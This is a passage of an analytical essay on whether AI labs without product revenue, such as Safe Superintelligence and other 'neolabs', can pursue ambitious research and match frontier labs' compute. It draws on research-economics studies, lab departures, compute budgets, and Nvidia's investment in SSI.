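How much a single launch shocks people depends on what other labs have released in the meantime. Critics also argue that a long silence makes the eventual shock larger. But if Safe Superintelligence launched a system only slightly better than the public models of the day, people would already be used to most of what it could do, because other labs had released their work along the way. The launch would be a great shock only if the system were far ahead of everything else.

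But secrecy is supposed to put the lab far ahead. In the example of the four advances, the lab that kept quiet gained a lead of 16 months, and the public met all four advances at once. If rivals had already found and released three of them, the public would have had only one new advance to absorb, but the lab's lead would have been only four months. A lab can't keep the large lead and avoid the large shock, because both come from the gap between its system and everyone else's.

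The best use of a large lead would be to release the system slowly. A lab with a 16-month lead could spend a year widening access from forty users to the public, and stop if something went wrong, while a lab with a four-month lead would have to hurry or let a competitor overtake it. This is a better argument for the straight shot than the wish for quiet research, and it fits Sutskever's remark that any plan would include gradual release. But the argument depends on the lab keeping to the slow schedule after the first users have shown everyone what is possible. By then the lab would be under pressure from the race it was founded to avoid and from investors who have waited years for a product.

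## Does the need for revenue make research less ambitious?

Supporters of research-first labs and supporters of a single launch both complain that customers and rivals push researchers at commercial labs towards safe, quick projects. The founders of Flapping Airplanes call this distraction. Economists have looked for the effect among scientists, newly listed companies and drug makers, and some prominent researchers have complained of it when they left AI labs. Yet in 2026 OpenAI, which has one of the largest businesses of any lab, settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

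### What counts as ambitious

A research project is more ambitious the longer it takes to show whether it works, the more likely it is to fail, and the more its approach differs from methods already in use. Someone with access to a lab's plans could check all three by counting the months to the first decisive result, asking the researchers how likely the project is to fail, and comparing the method with recent papers.

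A project can be ambitious in its scale without being ambitious in the novelty of its ideas, or the reverse. Training a model ten times larger than the last one may take a year, but it uses known methods and will probably work. A small test of a radical idea may take only hours, but it is likely to fail.

The definition leaves out how valuable the research is. Some ambitious projects are bad ideas, and a long series of small improvements can be worth more than a breakthrough.

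### Why a short horizon favours the known method

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models the choice between repeating a well-understood method (exploitation) and trying one whose chance of success is unknown (exploration).

The basic model has two periods, and in each the researcher succeeds or fails. The known method succeeds with probability p. The new method's expected probability of success, q, starts below p, but one success would raise the estimate to r, which is above p. After a failure, the researcher returns to the known method. The new method is worth trying if q is at least p ÷ (1 + r − p). For example, if the known method works half the time and one success would raise the estimate for the new one to 80%, the new method is worth trying if its initial chance of success is at least about 38%. The lower odds are acceptable because the researcher can use the result to choose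 a method for the second period.

It makes sense to give up more at the start when there are more periods ahead. Suppose a known method pays 1 per period. A new one has a 10% chance of paying 4 per period and otherwise pays nothing, and a lab learns which after trying it for one period. The lab expects to earn 0.4 during the trial, so it gives up 0.6. In each later period, it has a 10% chance of earning 4 instead of 1, an average gain of 0.3. Two later periods recover the 0.6, so trying the new method breaks even over three periods.

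| Periods | Known method | Trying the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 |

Even if two labs agree about the odds, the one that must show results within two periods should reject the new method, and the one with ten should try it. The length of the trial matters just as much. If each period is a year and the trial takes two years instead of one, the break-even point moves from three years to six. If the trial takes a week, the break-even point is three weeks, so even a very impatient lab can accept a 10% chance of success.

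All this assumes that the researcher can go back to the known method after a failure. If an employer instead fires anyone whose first period produces nothing, and the researcher has no other job to go to, the new method is worth an average of 0.4 per period, compared with 1 for the known method. The known method is then the better choice however long the horizon is.

Manso concludes that a contract meant to encourage exploration should tolerate or even reward early failure and pay well for later success. Someone who starts badly and finishes well should earn more than someone who does the reverse. The researcher also needs prompt feedback and a long-term commitment from the employer. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness, but also the use of new methods.

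A laboratory experiment supports the main prediction. Volunteers ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods and could either fine-tune the previous manager's choices or try a different location, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Incentives for Innovation* (2008). Ederer and Manso's *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* reports that volunteers innovated more and performed better under a pay plan that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success than under a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay.

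An AI lab's customers or investors can be like the impatient employer in the model. But customers also give prompt feedback, which explorers need under the model, so it isn't clearly an argument for a lab to go without customers.

### Long and short science grants

Most American biomedical scientists depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a public funder whose standard grant funds a specific project for three to five years. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit, funds people instead of projects, usually for at least two five-year terms. It lets them change direction and keeps funding them for two years if it drops them.

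*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. HHMI hadn't chosen its scientists at random, so the economists gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists in career age, past funding and earlier high-impact papers.

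The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The economists see this as a sign of riskier research, but the evidence is weak because the share of such papers barely changed. The scientists also changed topics more after their appointment and worked on newer ones, which is better evidence of exploration.

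Short grants can discourage ambitious projects. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop a project on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells because they thought it would almost certainly fail. Capecchi knew that failure would probably end his funding, and a more cautious scientist would have taken the advice, but he put nearly all his effort into the project. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

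HHMI offered more time, money, freedom and feedback at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The science blog Nintil points out that the main NIH grants now run for five years and HHMI's for seven, which is not a large difference.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham tried to isolate the effect of time. They offered American professors imaginary grants of random size and length and asked how each would change their research. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure, which protects them from dismissal. The effects were small. Changing a grant by 15–30% changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points, and the average professor would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year. Professors might act differently with real money, but their answers fit the example of the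 researcher who gets fired, since more time doesn't help someone who would lose their job if a project failed.

Funders without customers also penalise risk. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 NIH grant cycles and measured risk in four ways, including how widely the results varied and how far the scientist had moved from earlier work. On every measure, the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the safest tenth, by 4 to 11 percentage points. Yet it renewed novel work more often. Reviewers apparently like new ideas but dislike failures, so a list of topics can look ambitious even when the projects chosen are cautious.

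For AI labs, these studies support patient funding more than they support forgoing sales. A startup that has to win over investors every year or two may face something closer to an NIH renewal than an HHMI appointment. Leading AI researchers don't have tenure, but many could find another job within days, which may give them similar freedom to fail.

### Companies after a stock market listing

A company's inventions may look less original after it goes public simply because it chose to go public just after a breakthrough. To avoid this problem, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew.

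Companies that withdrew might already have been in trouble, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index as a source of chance variation in who withdrew. Companies often withdraw if the market falls in the two months after they apply, but two months of share prices should otherwise have little effect on what their engineers invent over the next five years.

Going public reduced the novelty of a company's inventions by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them, but did not change the number of patents. Skilled inventors left, often to start companies, and those who stayed produced less original work. Almost a third of the companies' patents over the five years after going public came from buying other firms, and these patents were better than the ones the companies produced themselves.

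The dot-com crash strongly influences this comparison. Almost a third of the listings that companies abandoned between 1985 and 2003 were in 2000, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013). Bernstein reduces this influence by comparing companies that applied to list in the same year, but the result might be different in a calmer period.

Later research disagrees about how much listed companies invest. *Comparing the Investment Behavior of Public and Private Firms* reports that listed firms invest less than similar private firms and attributes this to short-sighted managers. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used tax returns and found that listed firms spend roughly 50% more on research and development, relative to their assets, than private firms do. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (Feldman, Kawano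 and colleagues, 2018), also found that firms devote a larger share of their investment to research after they list.

Feldman's and Bernstein's results are compatible, because a company can spend more on research while choosing safer projects. *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms* (Gao, Hsu and Li, 2018) found that listed companies' patents rely more on existing knowledge and less often enter new fields than private companies' patents do. Gao, Hsu and Li think shorter investment horizons are an important reason. A commercial AI lab's growing research budget is therefore poor evidence that its research is ambitious.

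But these studies measure the effect of listing shares, not of selling products. The private companies also had investors, and many presumably had products. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so any effect will take years to appear, and OpenAI has not listed. Patents are also a poor record of what an AI lab discovers, because the lab can keep its best methods secret.

### Cancer trials that take too long

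Drug companies provide a more direct test of whether private firms avoid slow research. To win approval for a cancer drug, a company usually has to show that patients live longer. That takes much longer when most patients survive for a decade than when most die within a year or two.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) describes two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company paid for the 3-year trial for advanced cancer, while the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the 18-year trial for early cancer. The economists found the same pattern in cancer trials from 1973 to 2011.

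| Type of trial | Patients alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent cancer | Very few | More than 17,000 |
| Metastatic cancer (spread to distant organs) | About 10% | Nearly 12,000 |
| Localised cancer | About 70% | Just over 6,000 |
| Prevention | Does not apply | Fewer than 500 |

Treatments for early cancers might be harder to improve, so the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) examines cancers for which regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that predicts survival, such as blood cell counts for leukaemias and lymphomas. Among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with less research. Companies evidently would study patients with good prospects if they could get results sooner.

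A sensible public funder also prefers quick results, so the economists compared government funding with company funding. Both governments and companies were less willing to fund long trials, but companies were more reluctant. All six approved drugs for preventing cancer relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. The economists estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays.

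*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* disputes the idea that companies avoid cancers with long survival. It reports that in 2018 companies mostly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and many patients with three of those survive for years. But these cancers are very common, so their large markets could explain the interest. Budish and colleagues compared stages of disease as well as types of cancer, and a rough adjustment for the years of life lost to each barely changed their result.

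The remedy is also open to some doubt. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* points out that researchers need many trials to show that a surrogate predicts survival, and those trials use up some of the time the surrogate was meant to save.

Part of the delay's effect on drug companies comes from patents, which usually start to run long before a drug goes on sale. Patents matter much less to AI labs, but impatience may still affect them. Benchmarks, which give a score in hours, are AI's surrogate endpoints. The cancer study suggests that commercial labs will work hard on difficult problems that have a quick and trusted test, and neglect those without one.

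### Departures and cuts at AI labs

Nobody has studied AI labs in this way, so the evidence comes mainly from what people say when they leave and what companies announce.

Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after nearly seven years. He wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. In the Core Memory podcast episode *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger*, he said he wanted to do risky basic research.

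The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarises the researcher's complaints. He said all the major labs were refining the same design, the Transformer, and that most users couldn't tell their best models apart. He blamed the need to keep users and justify the cost of chips, as well as rigid teams and salaries so high that researchers wouldn't risk their jobs. A lab with no customers could also have the last two problems, especially if it had to match those salaries.

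Bill Peebles, head of the video generator Sora, and Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science, left OpenAI in April 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that Peebles left weeks after OpenAI announced plans to discontinue support for Sora. OpenAI was also dismantling Weil's group, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*. The company wanted fewer "side quests" and more work on coding and business products.

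When Peebles left OpenAI, he wrote in a note reproduced by The Verge that "cultivating entropy is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term", meaning that a lab should keep up a variety of work. But he also thanked OpenAI's leaders for letting his team pursue ideas outside the main plan, and said Sora could not have happened anywhere else. Sora was itself a product, so closing it was partly a choice between two businesses.

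Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, FAIR, was long one of the most open and independent groups in the industry. In October 2025 Meta confirmed it was cutting about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, but sparing the new team building its most advanced models. The next month FAIR's founder, Yann LeCun, announced that he was leaving to start a company to build AI that could understand the physical world. His approach was very different from the language models Meta was backing, which he had argued for years would not lead to human-level intelligence.

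Other accounts depend on unnamed sources. Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving* summarises a Wired report that attributes Tworek's departure to a dispute over research direction, in which OpenAI sided with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If so, Tworek lost an argument with another scientist, which could happen in any lab.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former employees, that OpenAI was favouring ChatGPT over long-term research and that other teams struggled to get enough compute. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied on the record that long-term research still took most of the company's compute and investment. Outsiders can't check either statement. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) describes Chen ranking about 300 projects in a lab of 500 people. A lab that size can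 pursue far more varied research than a startup with 11 staff, but the projects ranked lowest may get very few chips.

The Financial Times also reported in April 2025, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and could delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. These limits have less effect on what DeepMind studies than on what other labs can learn from it. Two months later, DeepMind released AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA.

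Google and Meta earn enough from advertising to pay for long-term research without selling any AI, so their changes are better evidence that competition narrows research than that the need for revenue does.

Labs may also concentrate on the existing approach because it works so well. In the earlier example, if the known method yielded 2 per period instead of 1, the new one would take nine periods to break even instead of three. A lab with patient investors and no customers would have the same reason to stay with the known method. Tworek himself praised Anthropic for achieving a lot through focus, with less compute and a smaller team than OpenAI.

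### OpenAI's mathematics in 2026

OpenAI's recent work in mathematics suggests that commercial pressure does not make all research timid. In May, a month after the reported break-up of OpenAI for Science, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. He had expected the maximum number of pairs of points in a plane that lie exactly one unit apart to grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

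In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In October the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of an error.

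This research was ambitious in the sense that it was likely to fail. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them, close to the new method's chance of success in the worked example. But the time horizon was very short. The model got most of the problems in a single prompt, and the agents needed less than four days for Navier–Stokes. Computers can also check proofs written in a suitable language, and OpenAI wrote proofs in such a language for about 45% of the October papers. Even an impatient company can accept a high failure rate when trials are this short.

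Distance from existing methods is harder to judge, because a lab can be ambitious in application, by aiming a known kind of AI at a much harder target, or in method, by trying to build AI that works or learns in a new way. The mathematics work was extremely ambitious in application. The systems behind it appear to be language models that reason at length, sometimes with many models working together, an extension of an approach OpenAI already sold.

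The origin of the mathematical method for Navier–Stokes is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. Anthropic is also a commercial lab, so the dispute adds little to the case against such labs.

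OpenAI's reasoning models are a better example of a lab pursuing an ambitious new method. The company published research on training models to check solutions to mathematics problems in 2021, and released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It sold access to its models throughout those three years. Tworek helped lead the work on reasoning models, and later said such work had become too hard to do at OpenAI. Commercial pressure may have grown since then, but a lab with customers was able to support at least one risky change of method for several years.

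Reasoning was quick to test, because a computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes. Tworek now thinks AGI will require continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work as people do. Researchers may have to wait a year to find out whether such a model is still reliable after a year of work, then change the design and wait again. Impatient labs have the most reason to avoid projects like that. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if they did, because nobody can observe how long an abandoned idea would have taken. Budish and colleagues make the same point about drugs that no company develops.

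## Can a lab without sales stay near the frontier?

A lab with no customers can wait years for a result, but it still needs chips, and labs with customers can buy far more of them. In November 2025, when Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had raised $3 billion, Ilya Sutskever argued that the company's compute for research was closer to its rivals' than people assumed.

### Sutskever's subtraction

Sutskever explained to Patel why a commercial lab can spend only part of its budget on research. He said inference accounts for much of the huge amounts such labs raise. A lab with a product also needs engineers and salespeople, and its researchers spend some of their time on product features. The lab then divides what is left among many lines of work. SSI has none of these costs and can put its compute into a few ideas.

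Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, which was more than SSI had ever raised. Sutskever didn't dispute the figure. He said that what mattered was how a lab used its compute, and that OpenAI's was fragmented.

Patel's figure is close to the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimated for 2024. Inference cost OpenAI another $1.8 billion that year, so serving customers accounted for only about a quarter of its compute spending. Both figures rely on documents OpenAI prepared for investors that September, so they include a forecast for the last months of the year.

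Both amounts have grown since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts OpenAI's inference costs at $8.4 billion in 2025 and gives a projection of $14.1 billion for 2026. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

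The table uses these figures. Its 2026 ranges allow for the possibility that serving customers now uses half of each company's compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2025.

| Lab and period | Compute per year | Serving customers | Left for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $17 billion | $8.4 billion | $8–9 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $50 billion | $14–25 billion | $25–36 billion |
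| Anthropic, at its rate for July to September 2026 | $39 billion | $13–20 billion | $20–26 billion |
| SSI, if it spent $3 billion over three years | $1 billion | None | $1 billion |
| SSI, if it spent $8 billion over three years | $2.7 billion | None | $2.7 billion |

The last two rows favor SSI, because they leave out salaries and anything it has already spent. Even so, OpenAI had eight or nine times as much compute for research in 2025 as SSI could afford with its first $3 billion. In 2026 OpenAI has between nine and thirteen times as much as SSI could afford with all $8 billion. The gap on this measure did not narrow, even though SSI more than doubled its total funding.

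Sutskever's conclusion would hold today only if product features and competing projects used up about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute. Mark Chen has said long-term research still takes most of the company's compute. Half of the lower figure for 2026 would be $12.5 billion, more than four times what SSI could spend.

Sutskever's point about fragmentation is more convincing for a single idea. If OpenAI divided $25–36 billion equally among the 300 or so projects that Chen described ranking in 2025, each would get about $100 million a year. SSI could back five ideas with more than $500 million each, so a researcher with an unfashionable idea might get more chips there than at OpenAI. But OpenAI doesn't divide its compute equally. If an unfashionable idea starts to work, OpenAI can move several billion dollars' worth of chips to it from other projects.

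### Proving an idea and building the best system

Sutskever also argued that a new idea doesn't need the largest possible computer. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped create in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer used more than 64 chips, which he thought might equal about two of today's.

Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard design only after researchers had tested it at larger and larger scales. He asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next Transformer and which would break down. Sutskever agreed about the history but said SSI had enough compute to convince itself and everyone else that its approach was right.

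He also conceded that more compute helps a lab build the best system, especially when everyone uses the same approach. A lab with a small fraction of its rivals' compute can therefore prove an idea but may still be unable to build a frontier model from it. To match a rival with ten times as much compute, it needs a method about ten times as efficient.

Such an advantage wouldn't last long if the lab's compute stayed the same. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. At those rates, OpenAI would make up for a tenfold advantage in efficiency in about 25 months and Anthropic in about 20, even without learning the method. A rival that did learn it could by then run it on ten times as many chips.

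Copying can also help the smaller lab. Most research compute goes into finding out what works, so, as Epoch AI points out, a competitor that learns this from the frontier labs could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. SSI can presumably use standard methods for the ordinary parts of its system and save its compute for the new parts, which it can't copy from anyone.

### What Nvidia bought

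NVIDIA (2026) announced its investment in SSI on 27 July, along with access to its new Vera Rubin systems, but the companies didn't disclose the amount. The $5 billion figure comes from Seetharaman of Reuters, who cited a person briefed on the deal and wrote that the two sides had reached agreement within weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives SSI's total funding as more than $7 billion, slightly less than the sum of the three reported rounds.

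SSI said the money would let it "10x our compute in the next 12 months" and that its research was now worth scaling, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. The previous November, Sutskever had said the company already had enough compute to prove its ideas. SSI had apparently since moved on to the stage where, by his account, the amount of compute matters more.

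SSI hasn't said how much compute it started with, so outsiders can't tell how much a tenfold increase would give it. But if SSI's compute grows tenfold in a year while OpenAI's and Anthropic's grow three- or fourfold, the gap shrinks by a factor of about three. A gap of thirty to one, for example, would become about ten to one. SSI would then need another, much larger investment to narrow it again.

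When announcing a funding round, OpenAI described an arrangement with Nvidia to use two gigawatts of Vera Rubin capacity for training and another three gigawatts for inference. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50–60 billion. At that price, $5 billion would build at most a tenth of a gigawatt, or a twentieth of OpenAI's training capacity under that arrangement. SSI could get more capacity for a few years by renting it.

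The investment is some evidence that SSI's research is good. Nvidia says it obtained "rare access" to the work before it invested, and it employs many people who could judge the research. Few, if any, other outsiders with that expertise have seen the research and then invested billions of dollars in SSI.

But Nvidia can profit from the deal even if the research is worth much less than $5 billion. Suppose a chipmaker invests $5 billion in a lab, and the lab spends $4 billion of it on the chipmaker's products, which cost $1 billion to make. The chipmaker gets back $3 billion in gross profit, so its stake needs to be worth only $2 billion for it to break even. An ordinary investor would need the same stake to be worth $5 billion.

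This reasoning applies only if the lab wouldn't have bought the chips otherwise and the chipmaker couldn't have sold them to someone else. Chips were scarce in 2026, so Nvidia probably had other buyers. But SSI had reportedly used Google's chips for its early experiments, so Nvidia gained a well-known customer from a competitor.

Nvidia also backs many of SSI's rivals. It announced a significant investment in Thinking Machines Lab and a plan to supply the lab with at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems from early 2027. Radical Ventures says Nvidia invests more actively in companies that make AI models than any venture fund does. Because Nvidia has a stake in most of the contenders, it doesn't need to know which one will win. It can also afford some mistakes, since it earned about $120 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026, and $5 billion is roughly two weeks of that.

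### Borrowing against sales

Selling shares pays for only part of a lab's computers. By Radical Ventures' count, all the neolabs together had raised $40 billion. At Huang's price, the gigawatt that Nvidia promised Thinking Machines would cost more than that. Someone else therefore has to pay for most of the buildings and chips and rent them to the lab.

The companies that build data centres often borrow to do so, and their lenders want to know how the lab will pay its rent. In November 2025, when Anthropic's sales were running below $9 billion a year, it announced $50 billion of investment in American data centres. Epoch AI later identified nearly $50 billion of debt associated with the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's sales rose sharply in 2026. Lenders were evidently willing to bet on sales that Anthropic had not yet made, but Anthropic could show them a growing business,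 while SSI can only promise a future one. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer would "reveal itself."

Long contracts also make compute cheaper. Anthropic told investors that short-term compute cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals, as Nolan reported, and it bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter. A lab that can't promise to pay five years from now may have to buy more of its compute on short-term contracts, unless a supplier such as Nvidia gives it better terms. The lab would then get fewer chips per dollar than the table implies.

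### What the neolabs have achieved

By Radical Ventures' count, neolabs have raised about $1 billion each on average, while the few frontier labs have raised nearly $400 billion in total. Since the start of 2025, eight neolabs in North America and Europe have raised at least $1 billion in a single round.

Most of this money is too new to have produced much, and many neolabs have barely had time to install their computers. According to Radical Ventures, neolabs raised about $26 billion in the latest two quarters it examined, two-thirds of everything they have ever received, while OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT.

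Some have released products. World Labs launched Marble, which generates three-dimensional scenes from text or pictures, in November 2025. Inception Labs sells Mercury, a language model whose main attraction is speed. It produces blocks of text and refines them, whereas most models write one token at a time. Neither company built its product to compete with the leading labs' best general-purpose models.

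Thinking Machines tried something closer to that with Inkling, which it released within about a year and a half of its founding. FutureSearch, citing the independent tester Artificial Analysis, says Inkling debuted roughly 20 points below the frontier on the tester's Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests. The top five models at the time, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, scored at least in the mid-to-high 50s, so Inkling probably scored in the high 30s.

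The gap is large, but it is imperfect evidence of how labs without sales fare, because Thinking Machines had been selling Tinker for months before Inkling came out, and a company's first model is usually not its best. The result mainly suggests that famous researchers and a couple of billion dollars are no longer enough to get a new lab to the frontier quickly.

Radical Ventures calls OpenAI and Anthropic "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the frontier, but both did so when frontier models were much cheaper. Anthropic had trained the first Claude about a year after its founding, and by the end of 2022 the two companies together had raised less than SSI has raised so far. Their success shows that a small team could once reach the frontier on a few billion dollars.

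Neolabs have also found it hard to keep their founders. SSI lost Daniel Gross to Meta in 2025. Thinking Machines lost Andrew Tulloch to Meta that October, and in January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. Radical Ventures says the established labs can offer people ten times their pay when a neolab gets into trouble. If a company of 50 people depends on the ideas of a few researchers, losing one of those researchers may harm it more than a shortage of chips would.

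Larger companies have usually absorbed such labs by hiring their leaders and licensing their technology. In 2024 Microsoft did this with Inflection, Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI. All three labs were slightly older than most neolabs. Inflection and Character.AI were absorbed even though they had popular chatbots. Radical Ventures treats absorption as the base case for neolabs, between joining the frontier and running out of money. Its forecast carries some weight because it invests in neolabs and would benefit from a more optimistic one. It also expects buyers to become harder to find, since most of the large technology companies already have partners.

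FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will reach the frontier in early 2029. SSI would qualify with a model that outsiders can test and that ranks in the top five on the Intelligence Index, or with a secret model that credible reports and an independent expert say is equally good. FutureSearch seems to have made the forecast in late July or August 2026, because it discusses the Nvidia deal and treats an August release as still possible. It compares SSI with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models have since overtaken. The forecast is an informed guess about a company that has shown outsiders almost nothing, and FutureSearch allows for dates well into the 2030s.

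### DeepSeek and its hedge fund

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a lab that got close to the frontier on its founder's money. Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022. When Liang set up DeepSeek the following year, the lab already had a large computer and an owner who didn't need it to earn money soon. In July 2024 Liang told the Chinese business site 36Kr that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise funds, and that its problem was American chip restrictions, not money.

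DeepSeek published its V3 model that December. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier. The company reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time, which at $2 an hour comes to $5.6 million. DeepSeek had said this figure left out earlier research and trial runs, but many people took it as the cost of building a frontier model. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the servers behind DeepSeek's work had cost about $1.6 billion. That month DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1.

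A wealthy owner can therefore replace both customers and outside investors for a while. However, DeepSeek began selling access to its models in 2024, at prices so low that larger Chinese companies cut theirs. DeepSeek is better evidence that a lab can do without profits than without sales.

DeepSeek also had the advantage of following other companies, which had already shown that large language models worked and that models could learn to reason at length. It could therefore use its compute to do the same things more cheaply. Epoch AI describes this kind of saving, although DeepSeek also added efficient methods of its own. SSI doesn't have this advantage, because it is trying to do something that nobody has shown to be possible.

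By late 2026 DeepSeek was no longer the obvious leader even among developers that publish their weights. In October Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its index of cybersecurity skills was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, a publicly listed company that sells its models. GLM-5.3 performed about as well on the index as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so they were at least that far behind on this measure.

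These results don't show that DeepSeek fell behind for lack of sales, because cybersecurity is only one skill and chip restrictions affect every Chinese lab. But one hedge fund could hardly pay for a frontier lab at today's prices. Suppose a fund manages $10 billion, charges 1% a year and keeps a fifth of the profits. If its investments gain 20%, it earns $500 million before paying its own staff. That is a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 and no more than 2% of what it has for 2026. In a year without profits, the fund earns only $100 million.

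### When investors lose confidence

Most neolabs have no such owner and have to keep raising money from investors, whose confidence in AI fell in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5% and closed about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip shares fell further, with their main index losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

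A slump in AI stocks can hurt a private lab even though its own shares aren't listed. Venture funds value labs partly by comparing them with similar listed companies, and the funds' own investors may become reluctant to give them more money. Companies like Nvidia, which invest some of their profits in labs, may cut back at the same time. SSI is especially exposed because most of its money came from a chipmaker, which a slump would also hurt.

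So far there is little sign that the fall has stopped labs from raising money. Flapping Airplanes raised its $1 billion in October, before the worst of it. OpenAI cut the target for its latest round, but its sales had also levelled off, so the market may not have been the main reason. Private rounds take months to arrange, so any effect on neolabs might not show until 2027.

Anthropic's listing suggests that investors were still willing to pay for a lab with fast-growing sales. On 17 November, less than two weeks after the Nasdaq's plunge, Anthropic estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. Selling every share on offer at $78, including the underwriters' extra shares, would have raised $74 billion. The listing raised $81.3 billion, so demand must have been stronger than the company had planned for. No lab without revenue has tried to raise money on that scale in any market.

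A lab's funding risk depends on how often it has to raise money as well as how much it needs. Suppose investors refuse to fund labs without revenue in one year out of five, at random. A lab that raises money every two years will do so five times in a decade, and the chance that at least one attempt falls in a bad year is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If it raises enough each time to last five years, it needs only two rounds and the risk falls to 36%. On Sutskever's timetable of 5 to 20 years, SSI may need several more rounds.

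Sales don't fully protect a lab either. Anthropic has to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for compute by 2030 whether or not its customers stay, while a lab with few commitments can stop buying chips. If SSI's 50 or so employees cost $2 million each a year, $1 billion would pay them for a decade. SSI could easily survive a long slump that way, but it would have to stop scaling up its research while better-funded rivals continued.

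## What does real use reveal that testing misses?

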